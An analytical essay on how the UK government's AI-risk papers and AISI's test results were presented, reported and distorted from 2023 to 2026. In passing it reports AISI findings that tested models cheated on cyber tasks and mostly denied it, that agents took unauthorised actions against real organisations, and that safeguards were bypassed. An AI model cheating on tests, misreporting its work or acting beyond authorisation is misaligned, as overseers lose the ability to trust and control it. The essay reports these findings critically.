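Rishi Sunak presented the 2023 papers himself, at the Royal Society on 26 October. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called the government's decision to publish its analysis of AI's risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, a "highly unusual step". He said the reports gave "a stark warning". He listed the risks, starting with chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, and ending with loss of control, which he placed among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He then quoted hundreds of AI experts, who had signed a statement earlier that year that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

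Sunak kept the papers' main caveats. He told people not to lose sleep over extinction and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But some newsrooms led with the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which came from the experts' statement and was not a finding of the papers.

One of the papers led to LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), which accurately reported experts' call for governments to give the risk of extinction from AI a similar priority to pandemics and nuclear war. The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics or nuclear war, Sunak warns*, presented the risks as equally large, which the experts had not said. The same article attributed forecasts about cyber attacks and fraud by 2025 to the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), although they match Annex B, which names no author.

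Other outlets led with the limited claim in Annex A that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat. City AM attributed this claim to the Prime Minister's office in its headline, *No10: We can’t rule out AI posing ‘existential threat’ to humanity*, and wrote that officials had "admitted" it, although GO-Science had labelled the annex "not a statement of government policy". City AM also reported that such a threat was "highly unlikely", but attributed this view to GO-Science's own experts, whereas the annex attributed it to many of the outside experts whom staff had consulted.

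*Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023), in the Irish news site The Journal, kept more of the original. It reported that many experts saw a very low likelihood of disaster and few plausible routes to it, and that the paper drew on UK intelligence. The government's press release had used similar words about the three papers together, but Annex B was the one that listed intelligence assessments among its sources. A reader of the article could easily have concluded that British intelligence had evidence of a threat to humanity.

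The fullest of these accounts was *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?* (Landi, 2023), an explainer from the Press Association news agency. It followed the sentence about an existential threat with the experts' doubts and Sunak's reassurance, and also covered jobs, fraud and the benefits officials expected from better AI. Even this explainer gave no test scores, so its readers learned about the government's fears but not its evidence about current systems.

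Journalists therefore largely kept the caveats about probability, at least in the body of these articles, but they merged three papers, a speech and an experts' statement into one government warning. This was easy to do because the government had released the papers and the speech together.

### From discussion paper to official source

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries of eight roundtables held at Bletchley the following week, each agreed with the roundtable's chair. The summary of the session on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, repeats the sentence from Annex A almost word for word.

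The summary no longer mentions that many experts considered the threat highly unlikely, and instead describes the question as "an active discussion among AI researchers". It also states that current models pose no existential risk and that nobody knows whether systems able to evade human control will ever exist. These caveats are fair, but they don't show as clearly how sceptical many experts were. The session also went further than the papers on policy, suggesting that governments might restrict or even pause some frontier development.

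Another roundtable concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out cyber attacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The discussion paper contained no evidence for this because studies had not yet compared AI with web search.

On 2 November, the second day of the summit, the government set out its plans for AISI in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which refers readers to the discussion paper for details of the "significant risks" from advanced AI. A week earlier, officials had presented the discussion paper as the start of a conversation. The government was now using it as part of its case for a new public body, although the paper was no more reliable than before.

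Sunak had already used the papers to argue that the government should test AI instead of rushing to regulate it, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The papers did not recommend this policy. Their uncertainty about future models supports testing those models, but it is a poor reason to delay laws on harms that AI was already causing.

### The first reactions from researchers

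On the day of the speech, the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with comments from scientists, gathered reactions from 22 people in *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*. Only ten of them mentioned the papers, and the others responded to the speech or the coming summit. None of the 22 questioned a test score, a compute figure or the surveys of researchers in the papers.

Several experts assessed the papers as summaries. Maria Liakata, a professor of language processing at Queen Mary University of London, thought they synthesised the literature well. She declared that she had advised GO-Science on its report. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, who had no declared part in the work, called the discussion paper a good summary of the state of AI.

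Liakata wanted more academic experts in language technology and social science to take part, because the consequences were too important to leave to large technology companies. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought officials had focused too much on large language models. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called their neglect of AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight".

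The most substantial scientific objection came from Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath, whose research the papers cited. His team's theory was that emergent abilities come from memory, language skill and learning from examples. He concluded from this that people could deploy these models without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities, and that making the models larger was unlikely to make them able to reason.

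The first conclusion goes further than the theory supports. Even if his explanation of a model's abilities is right, a model that learns a dangerous task from examples can still do harm. The second conclusion is hard to test because developers have since improved models in other ways too, such as training them to reason step by step. Whatever caused the improvement, some models can now complete long attacks on simulated company networks without help, so his reassurance about the models of 2023 doesn't apply to later ones.

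Two researchers corrected Sunak's claim that only AI developers were testing AI for safety. Mike Cook of King's College London pointed out that public organisations and research laboratories around the world also tested it. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham added that the companies hired outside testers. GO-Science staff had been more careful in Annex A, writing only that the most extensive evaluations tended to come from developers.

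### Present harms against future risks

The sharpest dispute concerned the government's priorities. In an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, more than 100 organisations accused the government of neglecting the harm that AI was already doing. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over how organisations use data, coordinated the letter. Connected by Data's press release, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), sets out the complaint that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

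UNI Global Union, an international union federation, published a longer extract, in which the signatories called the summit a closed-door event, too focused on speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The TUC's version shows that they also criticised the UK government by quoting its discussion paper, which opened by predicting that the technology would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already helping to decide who got hired and fired, while working people were not represented.

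This criticism does not depend on whether catastrophic risks are real. Ministers have limited time and money, and the £100 million taskforce from which AISI grew focused on threats to public safety and global security. Companies that build frontier models may also prefer to discuss hypothetical future systems, because doing so distracts from how they gather data and sell products today. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, made a related argument inside the summit. As head of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, she warned government leaders and company executives that a few firms were entrenching their dominance.

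In his speech, Sunak cited the fight against benefit fraud as one way the government was using AI for good. Wheeler replied that an algorithm in Michigan had led to false accusations of such fraud against more than 30,000 people between 2013 and 2015, and an Australian one to accusations against around 400,000. Neither was frontier AI. A government that defines its subject as the most advanced general-purpose models can overlook systems like these, even though they have already harmed far more people than any rogue chatbot. Kieran Zucker of the University of Leeds similarly objected to this definition, arguing that most of the risks applied equally to specialised systems already on sale.

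Yet Wheeler was also the clearest defender of the government's attention to frontier risks, which she considered "not over-hyped". She argued that governments can't wait for evidence of harm when a mistake may be irreversible. If a company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it or track its use. The authorities had been slow to address AI's existing harms, and she did not want them to repeat the mistake with larger ones. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought existential risks were not imminent, but wanted work on international rules to begin at once because countries would take a long time to agree.

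In the discussion paper, officials had already noted the argument that a focus on such risks distracts from present harms, and they had included a chapter on misinformation, jobs and bias. The UK government said in its press release that the summit would also discuss elections, bias, crime and online safety, and that other national and international efforts covered AI's other risks. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the paper's publication "a watershed moment", saying that no other country had formally summarised the dangers.

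The critics' case is weaker against the papers than against the summit. Mittelstadt had expected the papers to dwell on far-fetched dangers and was relieved to find more about known, near-term ones. Ramchurn even thought officials were moving away from existential risk. But discussing near-term harms in a paper does not fund work on them or give people concerned about them a seat at a meeting. Computer Weekly reported that a Royal Society panel had argued on 25 October that talk of existential risk, including in the media, was drawing attention away from current harms, and the next day's headlines gave the panel more reason to think so.

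Neither side measured whether attention to one kind of risk had reduced attention to the other, so the dispute rested mostly on plausible arguments. The summit did include a roundtable on AI's effects on society. Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, and the participants used the government's own vocabulary to describe known frontier AI as an "existential threat" to democracy and human rights.

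Later events partly supported both sides. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh predicted in 2023 that the new institute would focus narrowly on national security, probably in close collaboration with dominant companies. By the end of 2025 the institute had a new name and a narrower remit, and its Trends Report had no section on bias. But AI's ability to carry out cyber attacks, which was mostly a subject of forecasts in 2023, had been measured by 2026. This supports Wheeler's case for preparing early, though it provides little evidence about extinction, the part of the debate that had drawn the most criticism.

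In *Government – and society – must be ready to adapt to artificial intelligence*, an article for the Institute for Government think tank, Gill and Shepley (2023) argued that ministers had to prepare the country for AI's domestic effects without doing less abroad.

### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee carried out its own investigation and published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, after hearing from 41 witnesses and reading more than 900 pages of written submissions. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, advised the committee.

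The committee used the 2023 discussion paper to describe how people might lose control of AI, and to show that companies had little commercial incentive to provide safeguards. It cited Annex B and several witnesses for the view that language models would mainly make existing crimes easier. But it also complained that writers on AI risk used inconsistent terms and methods, and listed the discussion paper and both annexes among its examples.

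To make its own judgements easier to compare, the committee used a scale from the National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies the country might face. On this scale, a "catastrophic" event causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. The committee expected the most immediate security risks to range from minor to moderate, where the upper limit of moderate is 200 deaths. It thought catastrophic events were unlikely within three years but would not rule them out. GO-Science had also declined to rule out the worst outcomes, but it gave no time frame or comparable scale of harm.

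The committee was less careful with a survey result. Officials had written that in some surveys of published machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a "greater than 10%" chance of human-level AI by 2035. The committee wrote that "industry respondents" predicted a 10% chance. It left out "greater than" and the low response rates noted in the original footnote. Calling the researchers "industry respondents" might also lead readers to discount the forecast as a sales pitch, although the surveys had selected them for their published research.

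The committee also used probability words inconsistently, presumably by accident. It called existential risk a "remote chance", but thought it only "highly likely" that no such event would happen within a decade. On the intelligence agencies' scale, "remote chance" means at most 5%, while "highly likely" leaves a 10–20% chance that the event does happen. GO-Science staff had made a similar mistake in Annex A, which suggests that people find it hard to use these words consistently even when an official scale exists.

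In its executive summary, the committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and warned ministers not to let them distract from more immediate priorities. The committee was milder in the full chapter, where it accepted that the possibility still worried some experts and that the government had a duty to monitor it. As with the Trends Report two years later, anyone who read only the summary would have got a firmer message than the evidence supported.

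The committee concluded that the government had recently "pivoted too far" towards a narrow focus on high-stakes safety. This view was close to that of the campaigners, who wanted more people included in the discussions, but the committee also wanted ministers to do much more for British companies and universities. It did not dismiss severe risks, and asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and for AISI to publish an assessment of the ways AI could lead to catastrophe, with warning signs.

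Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, had told the committee that no agreed warning signs existed for the more catastrophic risks and that developing them was part of AISI's job. Almost two years later, AISI's Trends Report gave extensive scores for chemistry and biology questions but did not say what score would count as a warning. The committee's request was sensible and remains relevant, because ministers cannot tell from rising scores alone when to act.

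Ministers answered some questions more fully than others. When the committee asked whether the government was expanding its efforts against near-term threats such as disinformation and cyber attacks, officials listed existing programmes but declined to say. The government formally responded on 2 May 2024, according to the UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Large language models*. Peers did not debate the report until 21 November, more than nine months after it appeared, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). In the meantime, AISI had published its first two sets of test results.

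### Ministers, industry and the press on the Trends Report

Ministers introduced the Trends Report in December 2025 with far less alarm than Sunak had shown in 2023. In the government's press release, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the report "puts evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the government's thinking. He presented testing as a way to gain AI's benefits for growth while keeping public trust. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser, called the report the most robust public evidence from any government body on how fast AI is progressing, but neither she nor Narayan mentioned a particular result.

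techUK, the technology industry's trade body, responded the same day with *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a chapter-by-chapter summary with page numbers and no criticism. It is a more careful guide than much of the press coverage. The writer told members that safeguards varied widely between companies, and that models still struggled with multi-stage cyber attacks and were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions. But the summary also repeats the press release's claim that AISI saw no "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", which is broader than what AISI had reported.

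Journalists and commentators drew different messages from the same evidence. The regulatory news service MLex ran the headline *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), which fits the report well. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, emphasised that safeguards were falling behind in its article *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (2025). The government, by contrast, wrote that companies were making "huge strides" with safeguards.

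AISI's results support both views and don't settle which is right. AISI measured a 40-fold difference in the time experts needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart, which supports the government's optimism. It also found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, which supports the auditors' concern. But it did not measure capabilities and safeguards on a common scale, so its data can't show which was improving faster. Both parties also have an interest in their own reading, since the company sells audits and the government wants investment.

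Such coverage spread the findings without checking them. Its lack of criticism does not imply approval, because the Trends Report was difficult to check independently without the tasks or the names of the models, which outsiders did not have. METR's time horizons have faced much more detailed criticism, partly because METR has published enough of its data for others to reanalyse. The International AI Safety Report is not a fully independent check on AISI's work, because AISI has provided its secretariat.

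### How three figures changed on the way

The body of the AI Security Institute's Trends Report gives eight months as "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that models completed half the time. AISI's own summary and the press release already left out that the figure was an upper bound.

Later versions mostly followed one of these two texts. The technology news site DIGIT repeated the press release almost word for word, including its limitation to "some cyber tasks". Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* followed the broadest sentence in AISI's summary and reported that the systems' performance was doubling in some critical areas. BABL AI kept the reference to cyber tasks but wrote that models completed them without human "oversight". AISI had said only that the models worked without human direction, which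 does not rule out people monitoring them.

| Where the figure appears | What is doubling every eight months | Only cyber tasks? | Upper bound? | 50% success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends Report, detailed section | Length of cyber tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trends Report, opening of the summary | "Performance in some areas" | No | No | No |
| Press release | Duration of some cyber tasks | Yes | No | No |
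| DIGIT | Duration of some cyber tasks | Yes | No | No |
| BABL AI | Length of cyber tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Hyperight | Performance in some critical areas | No | No | No |
| techUK | Figure not mentioned | – | – | – |

AISI and the government had removed the conditions before any reporter saw the figure, so journalists were not mainly to blame for the loss. When AISI published a doubling time of 4.7 months in May 2026, readers who had seen the earlier figure only in the news could not have known that AISI had expected the true time to be shorter, because the coverage had not described that figure as an upper bound.

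A second AISI figure changed when others reported it. Models succeeded at just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and at 50% by the time of the report. Hyperight's writer said this rise had taken "just one year", but AISI's summary gives no such period, and the report came out almost two years after early 2024.

The most popular finding outside the technology press was AISI's survey result that 33% of people had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reported all of these uses as therapy and described a "hidden mental health crisis". The survey can't support either claim, because it included people who had used AI for company only once, and AISI did not diagnose anyone.

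A story on the web portal GMX, *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, kept the one-year period and gave the sample size. But its writer also reported that "a majority" were turning to AI for social and emotional interactions, which contradicts the headline if taken literally. In this case AISI's summary was only slightly wrong, giving "over a third" instead of 33%, and most of the exaggeration came later.

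Headlines about AISI's work in 2026 had less room for such drift, because the institute was publishing single results about named models. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, is dramatic but accurate. AISI tested five models on cyber tasks, all five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The headline omits how often they cheated and that only five models were tested.

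### How independent is AISI?

The Lords committee raised the question of AISI's independence before the institute had published any test results. It warned of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it is supposed to oversee, and asked for stronger rules on governance and transparency at AISI and its parent department.

The worry arises because AISI depends on developers for some of its access. Anyone can test a model that is on sale or free to download, but only the developer can provide one before release or switch off its safeguards. Sunak said in 2023 that the leading companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access" to their models. Because the companies can withdraw that access, AISI has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, even if nobody asks it to.

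The AI Security Institute (AISI) also works with developers, and its home page features a new research agreement with Google DeepMind under the heading of a deeper partnership. Such agreements can give testers information and expertise they would not otherwise have, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether AISI chooses what to test or publish entirely independently. The anonymous scores in the Trends Report added to this problem, since companies got publicity for general progress and none was held accountable for a poor result.

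Wheeler pointed to a different conflict of interest in 2023. Sunak had argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, but his government also wanted AI companies to bring jobs to Britain. Its successor wants this too, and the department that houses AISI promotes AI as a source of growth, so AISI could face pressure from ministers as well as from companies.

AISI's published results contain no direct evidence that it has softened a finding, and some of them are awkward for developers. It reported ways past every system's safeguards, cheating by all five models, and agents that took unauthorised action against real organisations. But outsiders see only what AISI publishes, so they might not be able to tell if it withheld its most damaging results. The Lords committee's request for transparency therefore does not depend on proof of wrongdoing.

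When the institute launched, Rogoyski suggested judging it by whether it could get access to models from the United States, China and elsewhere, test them quickly, and influence how companies released them. AISI has done well on access and speed. It tests leading American models before release, and in July 2026 it compared recent open models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed ones. Its influence is harder to see. The government says AISI helps companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used, but usually only AISI and the companies know what changed as a result.

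### What governments did with the 2026 results

AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 brought the institute more diplomatic attention. Later that month, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from it. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she planned to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada so that the United States and China would not shape the technology alone. She also promised that in July the UK would publish best practice on testing AI models.

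In May, ministers cited AISI's research to argue for an agreement with Australia. *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), the UK government's announcement, says that new results on complex cyber attacks showed the urgency of working together, and that AISI's research "continues to inform UK policymaking". It does not identify a decision that the results changed. Officials may well have wanted such a pact anyway and used AISI's results as a timely reason to announce it.

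Businesses received more practical help from the National Cyber Security Centre, one of the bodies AISI works with. In spring 2026 the centre published guidance for companies on using AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. This is a sensible response to results that can't show exactly when attackers will gain a particular ability, since better security is useful whenever that happens.

On 22 September, the Prime Minister announced at the United Nations that the UK would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and transparently. Three weeks later, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which explained its part in this work. AISI wrote that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some dangers now arose while a model was still in development. It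 proposed working with developers on better practices, which might later become formal technical standards.

AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", which fits an institute that has no power to regulate and depends on companies for access. But the Lords committee had said in 2024 that it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms. AISI has since produced much better evidence about what frontier models can do, but its proposals still let companies decide whether to act on it.
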